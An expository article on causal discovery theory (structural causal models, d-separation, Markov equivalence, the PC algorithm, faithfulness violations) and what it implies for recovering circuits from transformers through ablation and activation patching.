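# Causal discovery theory and the recovery of circuits from neural networks

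## What are a causal graph and a circuit, and what does it mean to identify one?

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies when data are enough to determine which variables cause which others. Its central object is the causal graph, in which nodes are variables and arrows are direct causal influences. Its theorems establish how much of the graph an investigator can recover from observation alone and how much requires experiments. Circuit discovery is newer and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs internally. The goal of circuit discovery is to find a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a specific behaviour.

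Papers on circuits make causal claims, such as that certain components produce a behaviour, and support them with interventions inside the network. Much of causal discovery theory is about what interventions can and cannot establish.

### Structural equations and the graph they induce

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out the standard formalism, the structural causal model. Each variable Xᵢ has one equation:

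Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, the other variables that enter its equation directly, and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The sign := is an assignment, as in a computer program. For example, altitude helps determine the temperature at a weather station. One can solve that equation for altitude, but the rearranged equation doesn't describe a mechanism, because heating the station would not change its altitude.

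An arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a directed graph. Most of the theory assumes that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A path is any chain of edges between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The descendants of a variable are those one can reach from it by following arrows forwards. The theory usually assumes as well that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes. Under these two assumptions the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable,

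p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(Xᵢ | PAᵢ),

and every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This last property is the causal Markov condition.

The graph also implies independences between more distant variables, and d-separation is the rule for finding them. Three small graphs cover every case the rule uses.

In a chain, X → Y → Z, X affects Z only through Y. Suppose altitude affects snow cover only through temperature. Then altitude predicts snow cover across all weather stations, but among stations with the same temperature, altitude doesn't help predict snow cover. Conditioning on Y, which means looking only at cases where Y has a given value, blocks the path from X to Z.

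In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the middle variable is a common cause. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest that economic factors drive both. Conditioning on Y blocks the path here too, so if economic factors fully explained the correlation, it would disappear among equally rich countries.

A collider, X → Y ← Z, behaves in the opposite way, because conditioning on the common effect Y opens a path that was closed. Suppose a bell rings if at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but once you hear the bell, the probability that the second coin landed heads is two in three, and if you then learn that the first landed tails, it becomes one.

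A set of variables W blocks a path of any length if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in W, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in W. If W blocks every path between X and Z, it d-separates them, and the causal Markov condition then guarantees that X and Z are independent given W. Causal faithfulness is the separate, converse assumption that the data show no independences beyond those implied by d-separation. It can fail when influences along different paths cancel.

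### Interventions, total effects and direct effects

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(X₂ := x) means that the equation for X₂ is replaced with the constant x. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X₂ and keeps the arrows out of it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the difference from observation with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it, so knocking out A changes the trait and knocking out B does not.

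Three variables are enough to separate the kinds of effect that matter later. The linear model below comes from the same work:

X₁ := U₁
X₂ := αX₁ + U₂
X₃ := βX₁ + γX₂ + U₃

X₁ affects X₃ directly and also through X₂. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 3. If an experimenter raises X₁ by one unit and lets X₂ respond, X₂ goes up by 2 and X₃ by 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. This is the total effect, β + αγ. If the experimenter raises X₁ by one unit and uses a second intervention to hold X₂ fixed, X₃ goes up by only 1, the direct effect β. The other 6 units are the indirect effect, αγ.

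The same model shows why observation is a poor substitute for intervention. Let all three noise terms be standard normal. If we set X₂ to 1, X₃ averages 3. If we only observe that X₂ is 1, X₃ averages 3.4, because a high X₂ is evidence of a high X₁. X₁ then averages 0.4, and it also affects X₃ through the direct edge.

In a linear system the direct effect is a single number, but in other systems it depends on the values at which the other inputs are held. Suppose X₃ is 1 when X₁ and X₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing X₁ from 0 to 1 then changes X₃ from 0 to 1 if X₂ is 1, but has no effect if X₂ is 0. Neural networks are not linear, so a direct effect measured in one is always relative to the values at which the other inputs were held.

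### A transformer as a graph

The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, fits this formalism almost literally. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a vector, its embedding. Attention heads then move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each of these components as adding its output to a running sum, the residual stream, rather than passing it to one particular later component. At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and later components take linear projections of it as their input.

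Each component can therefore take input from every earlier one. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot take input from each other. Drawing an edge for each possible connection gives the computation graph, which is acyclic because the layers run in a fixed order. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers have used heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP. With the embedding and the final output as nodes, its graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. Each head takes input from the stream through three projections, its query, key and value, and counting these as separate edges brings the total to 32,491.

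An edge here means only that one component could use another's output. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which describe how much the later layer uses the earlier layer's output. Attention heads work in small subspaces of the residual stream, so two heads can easily use disjoint subspaces and not interact. The graph defined by the code therefore probably has many more edges than matter for any one task.

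A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, formally require only that it contain a path from some input node to some output node. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, also require that it be responsible for some behaviour, which is the only causal part of their definition. They define the function a circuit computes as the network's output when every node outside the circuit is disabled. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use a similar working definition, in which a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They note that what counts as a circuit then depends on how one draws the graph, selects edges and measures success.

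### Ablation and patching on one prompt

Wang and colleagues used a task they call indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI as a test case with GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with earlier work.

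The usual measure is the logit difference. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. For this prompt the logit difference is

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%. These figures need not conflict, since a model can rank the right name above the wrong one and still rank a third word above both.

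*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) prefers the logit difference to other metrics. A component that makes all names more likely raises the logits of the correct and incorrect names equally, so it doesn't change the difference. Contributions to the logits also roughly add up across components, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference can mislead when a model is confidently wrong, because almost any damage to the model moves the difference from negative towards zero, which looks like partial recovery.

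The crudest way to test whether a particular head matters for the answer "Mary" is zero ablation, which means running the prompt, overwriting the head's output with zeros, and measuring how far the logit difference falls. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, and removing that offset can disrupt the model in ways that have nothing to do with names. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice.

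Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what the ablation tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same grammar as the IOI prompts but with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the repetition, which the task depends on. They took a separate average for each template, so that a position holding a verb in one sentence would not be mixed with a position holding a noun in another.

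Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output from a single run on another input. Because the head does produce that output in a real run, the replacement tends to keep the later layers closer to their normal working conditions. When the experimenter chooses the other input to differ from the first in one known respect, the technique is called activation patching.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupt an IOI prompt by changing the second mention of the subject into the other name. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and its right answer is "John". The procedure takes three runs: one on the clean prompt, storing the activations; one on the corrupted prompt; and one on the corrupted prompt with the chosen head's output overwritten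 by its stored clean value. The score is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

with Mary minus John as the logit difference throughout. It is 0 if the patch achieves nothing and 1 if it restores the clean behaviour in full. If the clean run gave 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, the head would score 0.3.

Inserting clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts the component's output from the corrupted run into a run on the clean prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary.

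Noising and denoising can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that takes input from A and B. If C computes A AND B, noising either input breaks the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupt. If C computes A OR B, denoising either input restores the output, but noising only one has no visible effect because the other still suffices. An investigator who noised the components of an OR gate one at a time would therefore find C but conclude that A and B were irrelevant. Restoring a single late component can also be enough to recover the output, even when several earlier ones are indispensable, because its clean activation was computed from the clean outputs of the components before it.

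Patching also tests only what differs between the two prompts. Changing the third name to "Alice" leaves no name repeated, so patching between that prompt and the original shows how the model processes the repetition. It does not reveal components that do the same thing on both prompts, even if they are important for processing the sentence.

In causal terms, patching measures what the output would have been on one prompt if a component had taken the value it takes on another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the technique as applied causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In medicine, a patient either receives the treatment or does not, so nobody sees the other outcome, but researchers can run a network on both prompts as often as they like.

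Ordinary patching of a head measures its total effect, since everything downstream recomputes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate direct effects. It changes the head's output only along selected paths to a chosen receiver. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example where this is needed. A may affect C only through B, or A may affect C directly while B receives A's output and adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Whether an effect is direct depends on the graph, though. Wang and colleagues count paths through MLPs as direct, but not paths through other heads, so they measure a direct effect in a graph whose only intermediate nodes are heads. In the full computation graph, the part of the effect that passes through MLPs would count as indirect.

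### Identifiability

With graphs and interventions in place, one can ask when the evidence fixes the answer. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote a definition from Pearl and Bareinboim. Let M be a causal model, P(M) the distribution of data it implies, and Q(M) the answer to some causal question about it. Then Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions A if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A,

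P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

In other words, no two admissible models agree on all the data and disagree on the answer.

Identification can fail even with only two variables. In one model, X is standard normal and Y := X + U, where U is also standard normal. In another, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and X := Y/2 + V, where V has variance 1/2. Both models produce the same joint distribution, so whether X causes Y is not identifiable from any amount of observation. Setting X to 1 distinguishes them, because the average of Y moves to 1 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second. The answer therefore becomes identifiable once P includes the results of that experiment.

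Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine a unique answer. Maclaren and Nicholson argue that the causal literature has tended to conflate this with whether finite data suffice. They also require stability, meaning that a small error in the estimated distribution should cause only a small error in the answer. The mean is a standard example of a quantity that is identifiable but not stable. The distribution determines it, but adding a one-in-a-million chance of the value one billion raises it by about 1,000, and a sample of ten thousand will contain no sign of the change 99 times in 100. Without some restriction on the admissible distributions, no sample size is large enough to estimate the mean reliably.

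Whether an algorithm can find the answer in reasonable time is a separate question. The simplest method for recovering a causal graph tests each pair of variables for independence given every subset of the others. With 30 variables, that means 2²⁸ subsets, about 268 million, for a single pair. More efficient procedures need far fewer tests, so this large number is due to the search method rather than the question itself.

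Identifiability means something slightly different for circuits. In causal discovery, M is unknown and the data only constrain it, whereas someone studying a network already has M, including its weights. But more than one subgraph may meet the criteria for a good explanation. Méloux and colleagues therefore call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. Finite data are a smaller problem than in most sciences. Each run of the network is exact, and the sampling error, which comes from the choice of prompts (Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500), can be reduced with more computing time.

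The search, however, is harder. A graph with 11,611 edges has 2^11,611 possible sets of edges, a number with about 3,500 digits. Méloux and colleagues note that nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a complex model, and that existing methods instead judge each component separately by the effect of patching it. Judging components this way can fail even when a circuit contains just one OR gate.

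## What can observation alone reveal about a causal graph?

Observational data on only two variables may not reveal which one causes the other, however large the sample, as with the pair of Gaussian models above. Extra variables help, because a graph over three or more variables can imply conditional independences, and different graphs often imply different ones. With enough data, an investigator can narrow the candidates to a set of graphs that share much of their structure, and sometimes to a single graph.

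### The causal Markov condition

Inferring a graph from data relies on the causal Markov condition, under which every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This holds in a structural causal model because, once the parents of Xᵢ are fixed, Xᵢ varies only with its own noise term Uᵢ, which is independent of everything that isn't downstream of Xᵢ. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use the term "causal sufficiency" for the assumption that the noise terms are independent, which implies that there are no hidden common causes.

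If no edge joins two variables, some set of other variables separates them, and the parents of one of the two always form such a set. So if two variables stay dependent no matter what we condition on, an edge must join them. Inferring a missing edge from an independence in the data also requires assuming causal faithfulness.

### When two graphs are equivalent

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, start from four graphs over three variables. Each one splits the joint distribution in its own way:

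- X → Y → Z gives p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y)
- X ← Y ← Z gives p(z) p(y|z) p(x|y)
- X ← Y → Z gives p(y) p(x|y) p(z|y)
- X → Y ← Z gives p(x) p(z) p(y|x,z)

By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y) both equal p(x,y). Substituting one for the other turns the first line into the third, and the same move on Y and Z turns the second into the third. The three graphs can therefore produce exactly the same distributions. If altitude affects snow cover only through temperature, weather station records fit equally well with a world in which snow cover sets the temperature and temperature sets the altitude. The collider is different because it makes X and Z independent without conditioning.

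The theorem of Verma and Pearl extends this to graphs of any size. The skeleton of a graph is what remains when one erases the arrowheads. A collider X → Y ← Z is unshielded if no edge joins X and Z. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. (*Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) credits Frydenberg with the result as well.)

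One half of the proof shows that the independences determine both the skeleton and the unshielded colliders. An edge joins two variables exactly when no set separates them, which fixes the skeleton. Suppose X and Z have no edge between them but share a neighbour Y. Every set that separates X from Z must contain Y if Y is the middle of a chain or fork, and must exclude Y if Y is a collider between them, so the independences also determine which unshielded triples are colliders. For the other half, Verma and Pearl show by induction that when two graphs have the same skeleton and unshielded colliders, every open path in one has a counterpart in the other, so the two graphs imply the same independences.

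A collider whose two parents are joined by an edge leaves no such trace, because nothing separates the parents. In a complete graph, where an edge joins every pair of variables, all colliders are of this kind. Each ordering of N variables gives one way to direct the edges without a cycle, so there are N! complete DAGs (3,628,800 for ten variables), and all of them belong to the same class. This also follows from the chain rule of probability, which lets us write any joint distribution as a product of each variable's distribution given the earlier ones, in any order. The linear model with X₁, X₂ and X₃ above has a complete graph, so independence tests on its data could not determine the direction of any of its three arrows.

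### How much the equivalence classes leave open

The 25 DAGs on three variables fall into 11 classes. The empty graph is one class. A single edge can go in three places, and each gives a class of two DAGs. Two edges can also go in three places, and each gives two classes, one containing two chains and a fork and the other containing only a collider. The six DAGs with all three edges form one class.

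*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. The ten-variable case alone took almost 2,253 hours of processor time.

| Variables | DAGs | Classes | Classes with one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 36% |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 32% |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 30% |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 28% |

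The ratio of classes to DAGs seems to level off at about 0.267, although nobody had proved that it does. The average class would then have fewer than four members, but this average understates how much observation leaves open for a randomly chosen DAG, because larger classes contain more of the DAGs. Observation can identify the whole graph only if the graph is alone in its class, which is true of 4 of the 25 DAGs on three variables, 59 of the 543 on four, and about 7% of those on ten.

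Even when the class has many members, they may share most of their arrows. The completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, has the members' common skeleton, with an arrow wherever every member has that arrow and a plain line wherever the direction varies. For W → X → Z ← Y, the CPDAG is W — X → Z ← Y. The collider at Z fixes two arrows, but reversing the edge between W and X neither creates nor removes a collider, so the class has two members. We can list the members of any class by directing the plain lines in every way that creates no cycle and no new unshielded collider.

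### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, recovers the CPDAG from independence tests. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) runs it using only data from the graph X → Z ← Y with a further arrow Z → W. For example, a burglary (X) or an earthquake (Y) may set off an alarm (Z), which may prompt a neighbour to phone (W).

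1. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, six in all.
2. It tests each pair for plain independence. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, so it deletes X — Y and records that the empty set separated them.
3. It tests the remaining pairs given one neighbouring variable. Among cases with the same state of the alarm, a burglary says nothing more about whether the neighbour phones, so X — W goes, and so does Y — W for the same reason. The algorithm records {Z} as the separating set for both.
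4. It tests the three remaining lines, X — Z, Y — Z and Z — W, given two neighbours. All three pairs stay dependent, and there are no larger sets to try. This is the skeleton.
5. It looks at each unshielded triple. X and Y have the common neighbour Z, and Z was not in the set that separated them, so Z must be a collider: X → Z ← Y. For X, Z and W, the separating set did contain Z, so Z is not a collider there. The same goes for Y, Z and W.
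6. It propagates the arrows. The line Z — W still has no direction. If it pointed at Z, then X → Z ← W would be a collider, which step 5 has ruled out. So it must be Z → W.

Here the algorithm recovers the whole true graph. If the arrows had run from Z to each of X, Y and W, the skeleton would have been the same, but the algorithm would have had no collider to start from and would have left all three lines undirected. That class contains four graphs, one for each variable that all the arrows could lead away from.

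*Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) lists two propagation rules besides the one in step 6. The first applies when there is a chain Xᵢ → Xₖ → Xⱼ. A line between Xᵢ and Xⱼ must then point at Xⱼ, because the other direction would create a cycle. The second applies when lines join Xᵢ to two variables that are not neighbours of each other, and both variables point at Xⱼ. A line between Xᵢ and Xⱼ must then point at Xⱼ, because the other direction would force either a cycle or a new collider. Given causal faithfulness, causal sufficiency and perfect answers to every independence question, these steps return the CPDAG of the true graph.

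PC is fast because it conditions only on current neighbours. A variable's parents are among its neighbours at every stage, and parents are enough to separate any pair that can be separated. According to Glymour and colleagues, this makes the search feasible for tens of thousands of variables in sparse graphs.

The PC algorithm assumes that every independence test gives the right answer, but real tests can err. Because each deletion changes which tests come later, one wrong result can affect the entire structure, as *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast organisms, shuffling the order of the variables 25 times. Each run produced a skeleton of roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared under half of the orderings or fewer. This instability is perhaps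 unsurprising with so few samples for so many genes, but the order of the variables has no biological meaning. A variant called PC-stable removes part of this order dependence by finishing all the tests with conditioning sets of one size before it deletes any edges.

The main alternative is to score whole graphs. Greedy equivalence search (GES) gives a class of graphs a higher score for fitting the data and a lower one for extra edges, and it adds and then removes edges as long as the score improves. With unlimited data and a suitable score, it also finds the right class. In *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, Nazaret and Blei (2025) tested GES on simulated datasets of 10,000 samples and found that it made mistakes, especially when the true graph had many edges. The true graph consistently scored better than the one GES returned, so the errors came from the search rather than the score.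 Their version deletes edges as early as it can, and it recovered graphs closer to the true one.

More data would not help where a variable has no noise of its own. Verma and Pearl note that their theory does not fully cover variables that are deterministic functions of others. Suppose the alarm (Z) rings exactly when there is a burglary (X) or an earthquake (Y). Z cannot vary once we condition on X and Y, so it is trivially independent of the phone call (W). In step 4, PC would therefore delete the line between the alarm and the call, leaving the call with no cause.

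### Assumptions that break the ties

The theorem allows each variable to depend on its parents in any way. If the investigator restricts the form of that dependence, graphs in the same class can become distinguishable, even with only two variables.

The best-known restriction is that the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. Let X and ε be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y := X + ε. A backward model would have to express X as a linear function of Y plus noise independent of Y. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the residual (X − ε)/2. When Y is 0, the residual can be anything from −1 to 1. When Y is 2, both X and ε must be 1, so the residual must be 0. The residual is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, so the backward model fails. If X and ε were Gaussian, the residual would be independent of Y because the two are uncorrelated,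 and both directions would fit.

*Causal discovery of linear acyclic models with arbitrary distributions* (Hoyer, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) covers linear models that can mix Gaussian and non-Gaussian noise. If at most one noise term is Gaussian, the data determine the complete model, including its coefficients. If several are Gaussian, the data rule out only some of the DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. In one six-variable example with three non-Gaussian noise terms, the candidates fell from 12 DAGs to 2.

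Nonlinearity can also reveal the causal direction between X and Y. If Y := f(X) + V with V independent of X, then no model of this form fits in the other direction, except in special cases, notably linear f with Gaussian noise. This requires restricting how the noise enters. If Y may be any function of X and the noise, one can always construct an independent noise term in both directions, so observation alone can't identify the direction.

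The reliability of these methods depends on whether the restriction they assume is true. Glymour and colleagues defend the assumption of non-Gaussian noise by arguing that a sum of independent influences is exactly Gaussian only if every one of them is. But a sum of many influences tends to be nearly Gaussian, and Glymour and colleagues concede that the causal direction becomes harder to identify as the noise gets closer to Gaussian. They also warn that assuming a class of functions too narrow for the real process can give misleading results.

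### Hidden common causes

Without causal sufficiency, an edge in the skeleton may not mean that one variable causes the other. For example, power cuts might attract burglars and also trip the alarm. Burglaries and alarms would then be correlated even if no burglar had ever set one off, and the independences in the example above would stay the same. We therefore can no longer infer from those independences that X causes Z or that Y causes Z.

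The arrow from the alarm to the phone call remains even if we allow for hidden variables. Suppose a storm could both trip the alarm and prompt the neighbour to phone. The alarm would then be a collider on the path from burglary to alarm to storm to phone call, and conditioning on the alarm would open that path. Burglary and phone call would then be dependent given the alarm, but in the data they are independent given the alarm. Verma and Pearl call one variable a genuine cause of another when every model consistent with the data, including those with hidden variables, has an arrow from the first to the second, as is the case here.

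Sometimes the data reveal a hidden cause. Take A → B ← U → C ← D, where nobody has measured U. A is independent of C without conditioning on B, so B is a collider between them and the edge between B and C has an arrowhead at B. Likewise, B is independent of D without conditioning on C, so the edge also has an arrowhead at C. The arrowheads mean that neither B nor C causes the other, so something unmeasured must affect both. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm extends PC to such cases. It draws a two-headed arrow between B and C, and puts a small circle at the A end of the edge between A and B, because independence tests cannot determine whether A causes B, shares a hidden cause with it, or both.

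## How can cancelling paths hide a cause?

PC deletes an edge as soon as it finds a set of variables that makes the two ends independent, which is safe only under causal faithfulness. Let G be the true causal graph and P the distribution it generates. Causal faithfulness holds if, for any two variables X and Y and any set S of the others,

X and Y are independent given S in P ⟹ S d-separates X and Y in G.

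The causal Markov condition is the converse of faithfulness. Under both assumptions, the independences in the data exactly match the d-separations in the graph. For Gaussian variables, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, state faithfulness in terms of partial correlations. The partial correlation of X and Y given S is the correlation that remains after regressing both on S. Faithfulness requires it to be non-zero whenever S does not d-separate X and Y.

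The form of a structural causal model guarantees the Markov condition but not causal faithfulness, which also depends on the numbers in the equations.

### A cause with a total effect of zero

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) retells an example from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills can affect the risk of thrombosis directly. They also make pregnancy less likely, and pregnancy is a cause of thrombosis. If the two influences were equal and opposite, women who took the pill would get thrombosis as often as women who did not.

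A linear model with the same graph shows what happens to the data. Let all three noise terms be standard normal, and let

X := U₁
M := 2X + U₂
Y := 0.5M − X + U₃

If X goes up by one unit, M goes up by 2, which adds 1 to Y, while the direct edge subtracts 1. The total effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives Y = 0.5U₂ + U₃. U₁ has dropped out, so X and Y are independent even though an edge joins them.

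Suppose we run PC on unlimited data from this model. The correlation is 0.89 between X and M and 0.20 between M and Y, and neither disappears when we condition on the third variable. PC keeps those two edges and deletes the one between X and Y, recording that the empty set separated the pair. Since M was not in that set, PC marks M as a collider and returns X → M ← Y. It has lost one of the three true edges and reversed another. It also leaves no direction open, because this graph is the only one in its equivalence class.

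More data would not correct the mistake, because a model with the graph PC returned can produce the same joint distribution as the true model. In this alternative model, X is standard normal, Y is an independent normal variable with variance 1.25, and M := 2X + 0.4Y + V, where V is independent normal noise with variance 0.8.

A randomised experiment on X would show no effect on Y either. If the experimenter sets X to any value x, Y equals 0.5(2x + U₂) − x + U₃, and the x terms cancel. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define X as having a causal effect on Y if some two settings of X lead to different distributions of Y, so by their definition X has no effect here, although it appears in the equation for Y. This correctly answers whether changing X alone will change Y, but it doesn't show what would happen if something else blocked the path through M.

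The direct effect reappears when a second intervention holds M at some value m. Y then averages 0.5m − x, so each extra unit of X lowers it by 1. In the observational data, Y also falls by 1 for each unit of X among cases with equal M. But the collider model produces the same slope, because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. Setting M by intervention distinguishes the two models, since X and Y would then be independent in the collider model but are dependent in the true one.

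Cancellation is also harmless if the investigator already knows the causal order. Uhler and colleagues point out that, given the order X, M, Y, one test per edge is enough: the correlation of X with M, of M with Y given X, and of X with Y given M. Each correlation is zero exactly when the corresponding weight is zero. PC goes wrong because, without the order, it has to treat the unconditional independence of X and Y as evidence about the edge between them.

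### Causes that act only in combination

A cause can also escape detection when there is only one path from it to its effect. Let X and Z be independent fair coins, coded 0 and 1, and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because Z is. Likewise, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Z is. All three pairs of variables are therefore independent, so PC deletes every edge in its first round of tests and returns a graph with none.

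X does affect Y in every individual case. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 when Z is 0 and lowers it by 1 when Z is 1. Because Z is a fair coin, these changes average to zero. Randomising X alone would therefore show no effect on Y, but randomising X with Z held fixed would show the full effect. As in the linear example, X and Y are independent only because the numbers cancel exactly. If Z were 1 in 60% of cases, Y would be 1 with probability 0.6 when X is 0 and 0.4 when X is 1.

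The dependence is easy to see when all three variables are considered together. Marx and colleagues use a noisy version in which a biased coin flips the result with probability p, where p is below one half. If p is 0.1, all three variables equal 1 in 2.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for three independent fair coins.

Marx and colleagues propose weakening one part of causal faithfulness. PC relies on adjacency faithfulness when it deletes edges. This condition requires neighbours in the graph to be dependent given any set of other variables. 2-adjacency faithfulness requires only that a variable depend on one member, or two taken together, of its Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Marx and colleagues prove that if each pair in a triple stays dependent given the third variable and any set of others, one of the three must be a common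 effect of the other two.

If Y is the XOR of X and Z, then X is also the XOR of Y and Z, and Z is the XOR of X and Y, so data on these three variables alone do not show which one is the effect. Marx and colleagues give a rule that can settle the direction when the triple is part of a larger graph. Their assumption still does not cover a variable that is 1 when an odd number of three fair coins are 1, because that variable is independent of any two of the coins taken together. They say that nobody knows how often dependences among more than three variables occur in real data.

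### When the data reveal a violation

For some violations of faithfulness, no graph matches all the independences in the data. In the XOR case, pairwise independence implies a graph with no edges, but that graph also implies that X and Z together carry no information about Y, which is false. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, calls such violations detectable, following Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes. The cancelling triangle is undetectable because X → M ← Y matches all its independences.

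A slightly longer path can make the cancellation detectable. Suppose another variable W lies between M and Y, so that X affects Y both directly and through X → M → W → Y, and the two effects cancel. PC would delete the edge between X and Y and keep the undirected chain X — M — W — Y. The separating sets show that neither M nor W is a collider, so the chain is open, which implies that X and Y are dependent. But they are independent in the data. Weinberger reports that Zhang and Spirtes proved that if no triangle contains a cancellation, every violation of causal faithfulness is detectable.

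Their 2008 paper, *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference*, uses this to argue for weaker assumptions. It argues that some common defences of causal faithfulness do not support its testable parts, so researchers may as well test those parts. Procedures modified to work under weaker assumptions are also more robust when causal faithfulness holds. One of them, conservative PC, needs only adjacency faithfulness for its arrows to be correct, though it may leave some edges undirected that ordinary PC would orient.

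Other weakenings select from all the graphs that satisfy the causal Markov condition. Frugality assumes that the true graph has as few edges as possible. For the XOR data, this leaves three candidates with two edges each, one of which is correct. For the cancelling triangle, it gives the wrong answer, because the true graph has three edges and X → M ← Y has two. SGS-minimality is weaker still. It requires only that removing any edge from the true graph would violate the Markov condition. Both the true triangle and the false collider satisfy this requirement, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

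### How likely is an exact cancellation?

The main defence of causal faithfulness is that cancellation requires a coincidence. In the linear triangle, the weights must satisfy αβ = −γ, where α and β are the weights along the indirect path and γ is the direct one. The solutions form a surface with no volume in the three-dimensional space of possible weights. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved the general version for linear models: the set of weights that produce extra independences has measure zero. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exact cancellation is therefore zero. Weinberger compares it to the chance of hitting an infinitely thin line with an infinitely thin dart.

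But in a finite sample, a near-cancellation can look like an exact one. Suppose the weight from M to Y is 0.51 instead of 0.5. The total effect is 0.02, causal faithfulness holds, and the correlation between X and Y is about 0.018. With 1,000 observations, a test at the usual 5% level would detect this correlation about 9% of the time. In most of the other samples, PC would return the same wrong collider. The test would need about 25,000 observations to detect the correlation four times in five. With a weight of 0.501, it would need about a hundred times as many.

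Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (first published in 2003), describe this as a gap between two kinds of consistency. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each fixed model, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if its worst-case probability of error over all the models goes to zero, so that one sample size is enough for every model. PC is pointwise consistent under the Markov condition and causal faithfulness. Robins and colleagues had shown that no informative procedure can be uniformly consistent under those assumptions when the causal order is unknown, because at any sample size some models lie too close to a cancellation.

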